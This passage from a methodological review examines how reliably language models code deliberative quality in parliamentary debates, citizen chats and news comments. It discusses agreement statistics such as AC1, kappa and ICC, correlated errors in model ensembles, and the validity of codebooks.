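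$$\delta = AC_1(\text{ensemble, Liu}) - AC_1(\text{collaborator, Liu})$$

A δ of 0 means that the ensemble agrees with Liu exactly as well as the collaborator does. The limit applies in both directions. Liu argues that a model should also fail if it agrees with a human much more than another human does, because it may be exploiting the scale or giving the same score too often.

An appendix to the thesis repeats the comparison with the two people's roles reversed:

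| Indicator | Agreement with Liu, δ (95% interval) | Agreement with the collaborator, δ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | +0.09 (0.050 to 0.134) |
| Respect for groups | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | −0.01 (−0.042 to 0.021) |
| Counterarguments | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | +0.29 (0.192 to 0.381) |

All three intervals in the middle column lie within the limit, and Liu concludes that the ensemble can serve as a second coder on every indicator. In the right-hand column, only the interval for respect for groups is within the limit. Liu treats the middle column as the main result because the ensemble agrees least with Liu's codes, which makes it the more cautious comparison. But the thesis's rule counts high agreement against a model as well as low agreement, so this is not a good reason to favor the middle column.

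### How much the AC1 figures show

The AC1 values themselves seem too high. For weighted agreement, Gwet's chance term is

$$p_g = \frac{T_w}{q(q-1)}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $q$ and $\pi_k$ mean the same as before and $T_w$ is the sum of all the weights in the table of possible score pairs. With three points and linear weights, $T_w$ is 5. On counterarguments, the ensemble matched Liu exactly on 45% of contributions and was one point off on 21.5%, so the weighted agreement is $0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.215$, or about 0.56. The chance term is about 0.47. AC1 is then 0.17, while Liu reports 0.48. The reported values fit a chance term that has been divided by $q$ once too often.

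The next table shows AC1 values recalculated from the score counts and kappas in the thesis. The last row shows the results for a program that gives every contribution Liu's most common score, which is 2 for level, 1 for groups and 0 for counterarguments.

| Agreement with Liu's codes (AC1) | Level of justification | Respect for groups | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
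| Ensemble | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Program with one fixed score | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

On counterarguments, the ensemble is now 0.12 below the collaborator, which is outside the limit. On the other two indicators, it is just over 0.06 below, and new confidence intervals are needed to tell whether it still passes.

The fixed-score program does better than the ensemble on all three indicators, although its scores don't depend on the text. This result doesn't depend on the correction to AC1, because the program also matches Liu's scores exactly more often, for 70.5%, 89% and 50.5% of contributions, compared with 48.5%, 80% and 45% for the ensemble. On Liu's uncorrected version of AC1, the program would score about 0.89, 0.94 and 0.46, which is close to the collaborator on two indicators and well above the collaborator on the third.

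Weighted kappa does identify the program, because a fixed score always gets 0. Liu had registered kappa as the main statistic before anyone coded the test contributions. But the two humans' kappa on counterarguments is only 0.05, so the program would also be within 0.10 of them on that measure. When the human baseline is this low, an equivalence test can't be used to distinguish a coder that reads the contributions from one that doesn't.

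### Liu's replies

Liu discloses the change of statistic along with three other departures from the registered plan. The plan had described one main model and a comparator, each run once at a temperature of 0. Liu's reason for the change, the kappa paradox, is reasonable for respect for groups, where one score dominates. It is less persuasive for level of justification, because the scores are less lopsided and the ensemble and the collaborator reached a kappa of 0.57 on the same 200 contributions. Since kappa could detect agreement in this dataset, the kappa of 0.12 between the two humans probably reflects real disagreement.

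The kappa of 0.57 is also the best evidence in the thesis in favour of the models. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance when the ensemble and the collaborator both often give low scores, so the two must to some extent agree on which contributions are well or badly justified.

Liu also wrote the codebook, and acknowledges this as a weakness. An author may apply ideas that the codebook leaves out, whereas the collaborator and the models rely mostly on the text. Liu therefore expected the ensemble to agree more with the collaborator, and reads the result as a sign that it follows the written rules. Alternatively, the ensemble and the collaborator may both just be strict. A third coder could have helped separate these explanations, but Liu couldn't recruit one.

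Liu gave the top score for counterarguments to nearly half the contributions, while the collaborator gave it to almost none. Liu's main reply is that the codebook's wording caused this split. To support this, Liu reviewed the models' rationales for the 110 contributions on which Liu and the ensemble disagreed. In 55 of them, the models coded no counterargument because the speaker hadn't explicitly named an opposing view. In another 28, they gave speakers credit for weighing up their own position with a "yes, but". The codebook doesn't specify how to score either case. For one answer about separation centres in prisons, three of the models gave three different scores, depending on whether they counted answering an objection nobody had voiced as engagement.

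This explanation is plausible, and Liu proposes a clearer definition of the top score with worked examples. But nobody has recoded the contributions with such a definition, so the explanation remains untested. The four models also agreed with each other on counterarguments much more than the two people did, which suggests that the wording is only part of the explanation.

Research outside the study of deliberation offers better evidence that clearer wording helps. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts from each. All three coded every text independently, and 13 models coded the same texts using the same codebooks. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. When the researchers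 clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose among the humans and between the humans and capable models.

Nakamura and colleagues also found that models disagree with each other mostly on texts that divide people. They conclude that such disagreement often comes from an ambiguous text or rule, so researchers shouldn't automatically count it as the model's mistake. In Liu's data, however, how much the four models disagreed about a contribution barely helped predict whether the two people would disagree about its level of justification or respect for groups. If unclear texts were the main cause of the two people's disagreement, the models should have disagreed about the same ones. Liu and the collaborator may instead have had different standards for what counts as a good reason. Yes-or-no tasks are also simpler than DQI scales, where coders can agree that a speaker gives a reason and still disagree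 about how good it is.

### Related tests in Britain, Germany and Israel

*Framing Migration* (2025) tests models on a related concept, whether British parliamentary speech expresses solidarity with migrants. It compares two models and two human coders, each of which coded 100 samples into four categories. The humans had a kappa of 0.42 with each other. Qwen3-32B, the stronger model, had a kappa of 0.69 with one of them and 0.35 with the other. As in Liu's thesis, the model looks better or worse than a human coder depending on which person it is compared with.

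*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares models' coding of German speeches with about 2,000 expert codes of solidarity and its opposite. The best models, led by GPT-5, reached a macro F1 comparable to that of a human coder measured against the other humans. Macro F1 averages performance over the categories with equal weight, so a model can't score well by always choosing the same label. A model can agree well with people overall and still make systematic mistakes, according to the study.

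In *Comparing and Modeling Argumentation in German Political Communication across Arenas* (2026), two political science students marked arguments and types of justification in German texts, a task closer to the DQI's first indicator. The paper measures agreement with the gamma statistic, which also falls when coders disagree about where a passage begins and ends. Bosley and Liu gave their models speeches that were already cut to length, so neither tested how well models identify these boundaries. Shizgal and colleagues scored Hebrew-language Knesset committee meetings with the DQI and other codebooks, but mainly compared the models with each other.

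### Matching a weak human baseline

If the ensemble agrees with Liu about as well as the collaborator does, a researcher could replace the collaborator with the ensemble and report similar reliability. A team that can afford only one human coder could use the models as a second coder and recheck every contribution where the human and the models disagree. Liu recommends this for counterarguments.

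The low agreement with Liu's counterargument codes doesn't show whether the ensemble's scores are right or wrong. Liu's codes may be a poor standard for this indicator. If they contain a lot of noise, both a perfect coder and a useless one would agree with them poorly.

Liu considers the ensemble good enough to replace human coders altogether on the other two indicators, but this is hard to accept for level of justification. Liu coded 1.5% of contributions as giving no reason, the collaborator coded 10.5% that way, and the ensemble coded 20.5%. Although the ensemble passed the equivalence test on this indicator, a researcher measuring how often MPs make demands without justifying them would get three very different answers from these codes.

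To find out which answer is closest, someone would have to judge the codes directly. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a way to do this. Five models and three trained people applied a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from educators. An independent expert then made 855 comparisons between pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. For some items, models and humans agreed moderately well but the expert rarely endorsed either. A similar test would suit the 85 Commons contributions to which Liu gave the top score for counterarguments and the collaborator the lowest. An expert who read them without knowing who gave which score could judge whose reading was more convincing, or whether both were reasonable.

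## Tests against human codes of citizens' discussions and online comments

Comments and chat messages are usually much shorter than speeches in parliament, and their meaning depends more on what other people have just written. A model that codes speeches well may therefore code comments and messages badly. Tests of models on news comments, video discussions and text chats have produced results that differ greatly between indicators.

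### Trained classifiers

Until researchers could give a general model a codebook, they had to train a separate program on texts that people had already coded. In *Scaling up Discourse Quality Annotation for Political Science*, Falk and Lapesa (2022) trained such programs to code justification, common good, interactivity and respect. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, consistently outperformed classifiers that used text complexity and sentiment. The main difficulty was that experts had coded few texts and some codes were very rare, so Falk and Lapesa generated extra training examples for those codes.

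Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *AQuA*, combined 20 indicators into one score. They took BERT, an early transformer, and trained a small add-on called an adapter for each indicator, mostly using German Facebook comments that trained coders had scored from 0 to 3. To decide how much each indicator should count, they used 1,742 comments that crowd workers had also judged. Nine workers voted on whether each comment enriched the discussion, and the weight of an indicator is the correlation between the trained coders' scores and the majority vote. If $f_k$ is the predicted score on indicator *k* and $w_k$ its weight, then

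$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k f_k, \qquad \text{AQuA} = 5 \cdot \frac{s + 1.67}{4.99 + 1.67}$$

The constants are the lowest and highest possible values of $s$, so the final score runs from 0 to 5. Proposing a solution has the largest weight (0.40), followed by justification (0.29). Sarcasm (−0.15) and unsupported opinion (−0.11) lower the score most.

Some of the weights make little sense as measures of deliberation. Referring to what others have argued has a weight of −0.03, and asking a genuine question has −0.07. In transcripts from Europolis, a European deliberative poll, the lowest score went to someone who asked another participant how large a problem was. The adapters scored this question 3 on each of three indicators, which were asking something, addressing a person and referring to content. This makes $s$ about −0.42 and AQuA 0.94, lower than the 1.25 that a comment with a 0 on every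 indicator would get. The question therefore lost points for engaging with another participant, although Europolis's own coders had given it a 2 for interactivity.

Behrendt and colleagues were surprised that remarks about another user's personal characteristics had a weight of 0.21, one of the largest. By their counts, only 178 of the comments had a code for this indicator, and 177 of those codes were 0, so the weight depends on a single comment.

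The adapters had an average F1 of 0.78 on comments that Behrendt and colleagues had set aside for testing. This average weights each code by how common it is, so a program can score well by predicting the usual code. In the sample used for the weights, 96% of comments contained no insult. A program that never found an insult would score 0.94 there, while the adapter for insults scored 0.87 on the test comments. AQuA also identified constructive comments among English news comments with an F1 of 0.82, but Behrendt and colleagues picked the cutoff that worked best on those same comments.

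### GPT-4 on Stanford's discussion platform

Prompting a general model removes the need for training data. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on discussions from a Stanford platform where small groups talk by video without a human moderator. GPT-4 and eight research assistants rated 30 contributions to discussions about climate change and voting systems. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as that the contribution introduces new ideas or builds on what others have said. The justification item is about whether a speaker gives examples or anecdotes. On the DQI, a speaker who offers only illustrations gets 1 out of 3 for level of justification, so these scores are weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could code that indicator.

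The assistants didn't agree closely. They scored between 0.45 and 0.61 on a statistic that is 1 when all ratings match and 0 when ratings are as scattered as random picks from the five-point scale, which implies that ratings of the same contribution had a variance of about 1.

Gelauff and colleagues compared GPT-4 with groups of one, two or three human assistants by checking whether GPT-4's rating or the group's average rating was closer to the average of the remaining assistants' ratings. GPT-4 came closer than single assistants on all four criteria. Pairs came closer than GPT-4 on justification, but GPT-4 came closer on the other three. Groups of three came closer than GPT-4 on all four.

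Groups do better because people's random errors partly cancel. If one rater's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the raters err independently, the average of *k* ratings has an error variance of $\sigma^2/k$. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. GPT-4 rated justification an average of 0.64 points lower than the assistants did, and averaging many GPT-4 ratings would not close that gap. Gelauff and colleagues recommend correcting it by adding a constant to the model's scores.

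Outperforming a single assistant is a weak test here. A program that gave every contribution the same score, the assistants' overall average, would also pass it if contributions differ less from one another than ratings of the same contribution do. This is quite likely for the two criteria on building on others and prompting further discussion, because GPT-4's scores on them had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 0.8 across three events, compared with about 1 for the assistants' ratings of a single contribution.

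In another test, the assistants judged ratings that each came with a one-sentence explanation, without knowing who had written them. They preferred GPT-4's to their colleagues'. This may partly reflect GPT-4's fluent writing, which can make a doubtful rating look sensible.

Gelauff and colleagues then used GPT-4 to evaluate the platform's nudges, pop-up messages that invite people to speak after three minutes of silence. The platform randomly skipped some nudges that were due, which allows an experimental comparison. People made a request to speak within 30 seconds of 10.5% of the 27,899 nudges sent and 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped. GPT-4 scored the contributions that followed a nudge 0.03 to 0.07 points higher than those that followed a skipped one. A separate comparison of nudged and other contributions by 607 people also showed almost no difference.

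GPT-4's low ratings for justification matter little here, because they affect both sides of the comparison in the same way. A bigger concern is that a coder that can barely tell good contributions from bad ones would also find no difference. The result for speaking is therefore solid, but the result for quality depends on how well GPT-4's scores track quality.

### News comments on YouTube and Twitter

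Stolwijk and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods, with more than 50 measures. The 3,862 comments respond to videos from American news, partisan and satirical shows such as *60 Minutes*, *Hannity* and *The Daily Show*. The methods fall into four groups:

- **Rules and dictionaries**, which look for words from a list, an @-mention, or signs of complex writing.
- **Conventional classifiers**, which learn from hand-coded comments which words go with a code.
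- **A fine-tuned BERT model**, which also learns from hand-coded comments but takes word order and context into account.
- **Generative models**, namely Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which receive a prompt and no training on the comments.

The newer methods, BERT and the generative models, did better overall, but by how much depended strongly on the concept. The supplement, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, gives macro F1 for the models and Krippendorff's alpha for the human coders. With only two categories, one can convert between them. Suppose two coders disagree on a share $D_o$ of the comments, and on average they answer "yes" for a share $\pi$. F1 is then $1 - D_o/2\pi$ for "yes" and $1 - D_o/2(1-\pi)$ for "no". The expected disagreement $D_e$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, so the average of the two F1 scores is

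$$F_{\text{macro}} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{4\pi(1-\pi)} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{2D_e} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

apart from a small correction for sample size. A macro F1 of 0.75, for example, corresponds to an alpha of 0.50. The next table puts all the results on the alpha scale.

| Concept | Two human coders | Best conventional classifier | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
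| Interactivity | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Rationality | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Diversity: liberal | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Diversity: conservative | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The classifier results come from 773 test comments and the generative results from the other 3,089, so small differences between the two mean little. Dictionaries did worst. The best one for incivility reached 0.34, and none for rationality or ideology got above 0.06.

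On incivility, interactivity and ideology, every model agreed with the human codes less than the human coders agreed with each other. The gap was largest for interactivity, likely in part because the models were given each comment without its thread.

On rationality, Llama agreed with the human codes better than people did. This is possible because the human codes for this concept are very noisy. If coders err independently, even a perfect coder would correlate with one person's codes at only about the square root of the human reliability, or 0.48 here. Llama's 0.38 is fairly close to this limit. However, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.34, which suggests that much of what is predictable in these codes can be predicted with little understanding of anyone's reasoning.

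Accuracy is a misleading measure for rationality because the human coders marked only 18% of comments as rational, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time. Llama was right on 85% of comments but found only 36% of the rational ones. GPT-4o found 19% and GPT-4 Turbo 14%. With a longer prompt that followed the codebook almost word for word, Llama found 93% of the rational comments but marked about half of all comments as rational.

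Models with similar agreement with human coders can also give very different estimates of how common a trait is in a comment section. With the same prompt for incivility, Llama and GPT-4o had agreement scores of 0.50 and 0.46, but Llama marked almost two thirds of the comments as uncivil and GPT-4o marked one third. Human coders marked 49%. Follow-up research on similar comments deals with this kind of systematic bias.

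### A DQI coded by a model as the outcome of an experiment

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, relied on a model coder for the main result of a randomized experiment. Their final sample was 1,173 Americans in 391 three-person text chats, each about one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For seven minutes before the chat, participants did one of three things:

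- They talked with a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and the other side's view, and had instructions not to persuade them.
- They answered similar questions in writing, on their own.
- They watched an unrelated video.

Google's open model Gemma 4 31B then scored the messages for relevance and on seven indicators. The indicators are the same as the DQI's, except that engagement with others replaces participation. Gemma received the earlier messages in the chat as well as the one to score. It coded every message three times. Li and colleagues combined the runs, added up the indicators for each message and averaged the totals over each group's relevant messages.

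Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than those that had watched the video (a small to moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations) and 0.19 points higher than those that had reflected in writing. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed about the policy and was close to zero in the others.

Li and colleagues checked the scores by comparing Gemma's runs with each other, having Gemini 3.1 Pro recode all 10,486 messages, and asking three crowd workers to score each of 108 messages. They took the median of the three human scores. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC), with exact agreement in brackets. ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between messages rather than between coders or from random error.

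| Indicator | Between runs of Gemma | Gemma and Gemini | Gemma and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.85 (95%) | 0.55 (87%) | 0.57 (87%) |
| Level of justification | 0.91 (85%) | 0.81 (76%) | 0.67 (61%) |
| Content of justification | 0.73 (86%) | 0.40 (84%) | 0.31 (71%) |
| Respect for groups | 0.76 (95%) | 0.29 (93%) | 0.04 (73%) |
| Respect for demands | 0.87 (94%) | 0.66 (91%) | 0.58 (78%) |
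| Respect for counterarguments | 0.86 (90%) | 0.77 (79%) | 0.43 (43%) |
| Constructive politics | 0.87 (96%) | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (52%) |
| Total | 0.88 (56%) | 0.76 (42%) | 0.61 (15%) |

Agreement is highest between runs of the same model and, except for engagement, lowest with people. The first two columns cover about 8,000 relevant messages and the last only 89. Li and colleagues also chose the 108 messages to include low, middling and high scores. The human comparison therefore has more varied messages than a random sample would, which tends to lower exact agreement but raise ICC, so the ICCs with people may be somewhat too high.

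The raters were crowd workers rather than trained DQI coders, and Li and colleagues report how well they agreed with each other only for relevance. All three agreed on whether a message was relevant in 84% of cases (kappa = 0.55), and Gemma matched their majority vote in 94% (kappa = 0.74). For the other indicators, a low ICC could therefore mean that Gemma is wrong, that the raters disagree, or both.

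### Why 93% agreement can go with an ICC of 0.29

On respect for groups, Gemma and Gemini gave the same score to 92.6% of messages, but their ICC was 0.29. Suppose both models code the same 1,000 messages, and each gives 945 a 1 (no explicit statement about the group) and 55 a 2 (explicit respect). If 18 messages get a 2 from both models, 37 get a 2 from Gemma alone and 37 from Gemini alone. The models therefore disagree on 74 messages and agree on 926, or 92.6%, and the ICC is about 0.29.

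In this example, at least one model finds explicit respect in 92 messages, and both find it in 18 of them, about one in five. The high percentage agreement comes almost entirely from messages that don't mention any group.

Li and colleagues attribute the low ICC to most messages getting the same score, which leaves little variation to correlate. That is part of the reason, but ICC was 0.76 between Gemma's own runs on nearly the same set of messages. Gemma can therefore give unusual scores to much the same messages each time. The ICC is also low because Gemini often gives unusual scores to different messages, and the human median is almost unrelated to Gemma's scores.

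### What averaging does to the scores

Group averages look more reliable than scores for single messages. The ICC for the total score between runs of Gemma rises from 0.88 for a message to 0.95 for a group. Random errors partly cancel out over the 20 or so relevant messages in a chat, as they do when several people rate the same statement.

There is an important difference, though. Averaging several raters leaves the quality of the statement unchanged, while averaging over messages also mixes good messages with bad ones, so groups differ from each other less than messages do. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance in typical quality between groups, $\omega^2$ the variance in quality between messages in the same group, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of random coding errors. For groups with *n* messages, the reliabilities are

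$$R_{\text{message}} = \frac{\tau^2+\omega^2}{\tau^2+\omega^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\tau^2+\omega^2/n}{\tau^2+(\omega^2+\sigma^2)/n}$$

Averaging improves reliability only because some groups are consistently better than others. If all groups were equally good in the long run, $\tau^2$ would be 0, *n* would cancel, and the group averages would be no more reliable than single messages. With 20 messages per group and a message reliability of 0.88, the reliability of the group averages reaches 0.95 if only about 9% of the real variation in quality lies between groups.

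Averaging doesn't remove errors that go in the same direction in every message. Between Gemma and Gemini, the ordinary correlation of the totals rises from 0.77 for messages to 0.88 for groups, but the ICC rises only from 0.76 to 0.79. Unlike a correlation, this type of ICC counts a constant gap between two coders as disagreement. One model probably scores consistently higher than the other or spreads its scores more widely, and averaging doesn't remove either difference.

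The figure of 0.95 therefore shows that Gemma would give nearly the same group averages again, but not that human raters would give similar ones. They scored only three messages from each of 36 groups, which is too few to test group averages.

A constant bias in Gemma's scores would not distort the estimated effect, because it would shift all three conditions equally. The estimate would be misleading if Gemma's errors differed between conditions. This could have happened because Gemma was also the chatbot, and participants may have picked up phrasing from it that Gemma then scored highly when they used it in the chat. Re-estimating the effect from Gemini's scores would be a useful check, though Gemini also comes from Google. Human codes for whole chats would be better.

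Of the 0.23-point gain over the video groups, 0.19 comes from three indicators on which Gemma agrees at least moderately with people: level of justification, respect for counterarguments and constructive politics. This is somewhat reassuring, although none of the three differences is statistically significant alone. Among groups whose members disagreed, Li and colleagues also attribute part of the gain to respect for groups. Gemma's ICC with human scores on that indicator is 0.04, so that part of the result is not credible without human coding.

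### Which indicators transfer from parliament

Level of justification transfers best, if the coder has a scale with clear steps and can see the surrounding discussion. In the chats, Gemma agreed with human coders more on justification than on any other indicator, with an ICC of 0.67. Justification also had the highest kappa between Liu's ensemble and collaborator in the Commons. Both people and models coded rationality, a looser concept, much less reliably in Stolwijk's comments. Even the DQI's definition doesn't guarantee agreement. Two people who coded simulated citizen debates for *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had a weighted kappa of only 0.19 on justification.

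Constructive politics may be easier to study among citizens than in parliament. Nobody in the Commons debate on women's issues offered a compromise, but participants in the chats did, for example by suggesting fewer required hours for people who are ill. Gemma ranked messages on constructive politics much as people did (0.59) but gave the same score as they did only about half the time. Researchers can use its scores to compare groups, but would need to check them by hand before reporting the share of messages that contain a compromise.

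The model also agrees moderately well with human coders on engagement with other participants (ICC 0.57) and respect for their demands (ICC 0.58). To code engagement, it needs the earlier messages. Consistent with this, results were weaker for interactivity in news comments, where models had only the comment, though the definitions and models also differed.

Respect for counterarguments remains a problem in both settings. On a four-point scale, Gemma differed from the human median by at least two points on 13 of 89 messages. In the Commons, coders had trouble agreeing whether a speech contained a counterargument. Informal chat probably makes this harder, because people often disagree without naming the argument they reject.

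On this evidence, models' coding of content of justification and respect for groups doesn't transfer to citizens' discussions. Most chat messages mention neither the common good nor the people a policy affects, so a model can agree with the human codes on nearly all messages and still miss the few that do. Researchers who want to know how citizens talk about a group should either code those messages by hand or measure incivility instead. Models identify incivility reasonably well in news comments, but it is a narrower concept than disrespect, because a polite comment can still show contempt for the people it discusses.

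## Agreement among models and pipelines of several agents

Human coding is expensive and coders often disagree, so some researchers compare models with each other instead. When one model codes a text several times, agreement between its runs shows only that the score is stable. In the chat experiment, for example, Gemma's repeated scores agreed much better with each other than with people's scores. Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence, because a quirk of one model's training is less likely to affect the others. Agreement that agents reach by discussing a text is harder to interpret, because each agent sees the other's answer and may simply adopt it.

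### What a vote among three coders adds

Suppose three model coders each decide whether a comment gives a reason, each is right 80% of the time, and a researcher takes the majority answer. If the coders make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three or exactly two of them are right:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three coders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, majority voting raises accuracy to 89.6%. If they always give identical answers, accuracy stays at 80%, and the extra coders add cost without improving it.

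The identical coders agree on every comment, while the independent ones are unanimous on only 52%. High agreement can therefore be a sign that voting will do little to improve accuracy. A unanimous answer is also less reliable when coders share their mistakes. It is right 98.5% of the time if they err independently and 80% of the time if they are identical.

Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single coder. If one coder is right 90% of the time and the other two always give the same answers as each other and are right 70% of the time, those two decide every vote, so the majority is right only 70% of the time.

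### Six models and 100 committee meetings

Shizgal and colleagues used agreement among models to compare codebooks. Their 100 Knesset committee meetings, all on bills, took place between November 2018 and January 2026. The six models were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model specialised in Hebrew, and open models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral. They applied codebooks from four sources:

- **The DQI**, applied to long segments instead of speeches.
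- **Theory.** Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a codebook from academic works on deliberation.
- **Data.** The same model wrote one from ten other Knesset transcripts, once with an English prompt and once with a Hebrew one. The researchers then merged and edited the two into a third version.
- **Both.** A Google tool combined the academic works with the transcripts.

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the six models, averaged over each codebook's categories, and the categories with the highest and lowest alpha.

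| Codebook | Average alpha | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DQI | 0.40 | Respect for groups (0.60) | Level of justification (0.08) |
| Theory | 0.49 | Respect and civility (0.79) | Level of justification (0.20) |
| Theory and data | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management (0.69) | The chair's effectiveness (0.22) |
| Data, English prompt | 0.57 | Procedural decorum (0.83) | Emotional regulation (0.15) |
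| Data, Hebrew prompt | 0.58 | Decorum and tone (0.80) | The chair's efficiency (0.36) |
| Data, merged | 0.57 | Procedural decorum (0.80) | Emotional regulation (0.19) |

These figures compare each model's average score for a whole meeting, so they don't show how well the models agreed on single segments.

The low alpha of 0.08 for level of justification may be due more to the long segments than to the models. The adapted DQI gives the top code to any text with two complete justifications, and a segment of about fifty turns will often contain two. If most segments get the top code, scores barely differ between meetings, and alpha can be close to zero even when the models give similar scores. In the chat experiment, where the unit was a single message, Gemma and Gemini agreed well on this indicator.

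Shizgal and colleagues argue that high agreement among their models indicates a clear codebook. The models come from different organisations and were trained on different data, so their biases should differ, whereas human coders often share a background. If such models still give similar scores, the codebook's wording is a more likely reason than any one model's biases. Shizgal and colleagues conclude that codebooks drawn from data are more reliable than those drawn from theory and about as valid, but acknowledge that they did not examine how the models' biases affected the scores.

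### Whether different models make different mistakes

Models from different developers share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after controlling for developer. An ensemble of the best model from each developer may therefore be less diverse than it seems.

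Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent coders an ensemble is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

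On the main dataset, the average correlation between models ($\bar{\phi}$) was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Six models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about two. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

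In the three-coder example, a correlation of 0.39 could arise if the coders answered identically on 39% of comments and independently on the rest. The majority vote would then be right about 86% of the time, instead of 89.6%.

A larger ensemble doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on nearly every question, but many models often gave the same wrong answer, which then won the vote.

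Some measures exaggerate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. But each error is a forecast minus the same yes-or-no outcome, so a surprising event makes all three models wrong in the same direction even if they have nothing else in common. Mistakes in human coding have the same effect, because models that all read a speech correctly will appear to share an error wherever the human coder was wrong. Kohli's standard of 100 people reduces this problem, but even on items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

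These tests use questions with a right answer, or at least a clear majority answer, and coding political speech may differ. The messages from educators in *Agreement Is Not Quality* are closer to political speech. The paper measures agreement by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes that two coders both gave a message divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. It averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between models and people, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between models. The models evidently had common ways of reading the messages that the people did not share.

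Models do not always agree this well. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with each other less than people did on all six features of rituals it examined in ethnographic texts, such as synchronous marching. This suggests that agreement depends on the task, so high agreement carries some information about a codebook. But agreement among six models is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent coders. The Knesset study lacks the human codes for the same meetings that are needed to calculate how many independent coders its six models are equivalent to.

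### Whether a codebook gains agreement by measuring something easier

A researcher can always raise agreement by replacing a hard concept with an easy one, for example by counting polite phrases instead of judging respect.

The codebooks drawn from Knesset data leave out participation and the level and content of justification. They add procedural decorum, emotional regulation and how well the chair runs the meeting. Decorum is probably easier to code than justification because disorder leaves traces in a transcript, such as broken-off sentences and threats to remove members. To code justification, a model has to find a demand and a reason and then decide whether the speaker has linked them.

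The categories in the table suggest that subject matter explains much of the difference. The theory codebook's category for respect and civility has an alpha of 0.79, nearly as high as that of decorum in the codebooks drawn from data. Deleting level of justification from the adapted DQI would raise its average alpha from 0.40 to about 0.45 without any improvement in the models' coding.

This objection has limits. Emotional regulation also came from the data, but the models agreed poorly on it. The Hebrew and merged codebooks include a category for reliance on facts and professional advice, which covers part of justification. A fairer test would keep the concept the same and vary only the wording, for example by comparing a definition of justification drawn from theory with one drawn from transcripts.

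For measuring deliberation, the choice of categories matters more than the gain in alpha. A committee can approve a bill politely and in good order without anyone giving a reason for it. It would score well on decorum but badly on justification, the indicator that the DQI's inventors took most directly from Habermas.

### The check on validity

Shizgal and colleagues also tested whether the codebook scores follow the quality of discussion. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-6-luna, rated all 36,341 runs of three consecutive turns as good or poor, and the researchers averaged its ratings for each meeting. The codebook scores had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.66 with these averages.

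To check GPT-6-luna's ratings, two people rated 162 exchanges, with an alpha of 0.79. The researchers dropped the 14 exchanges on which the two disagreed, used 98 of the remaining 148 to choose among seven model settings, and kept the other 50 for the final test. GPT-6-luna's ratings matched the human ratings on 82% of those 50, with a macro F1 of 0.77.

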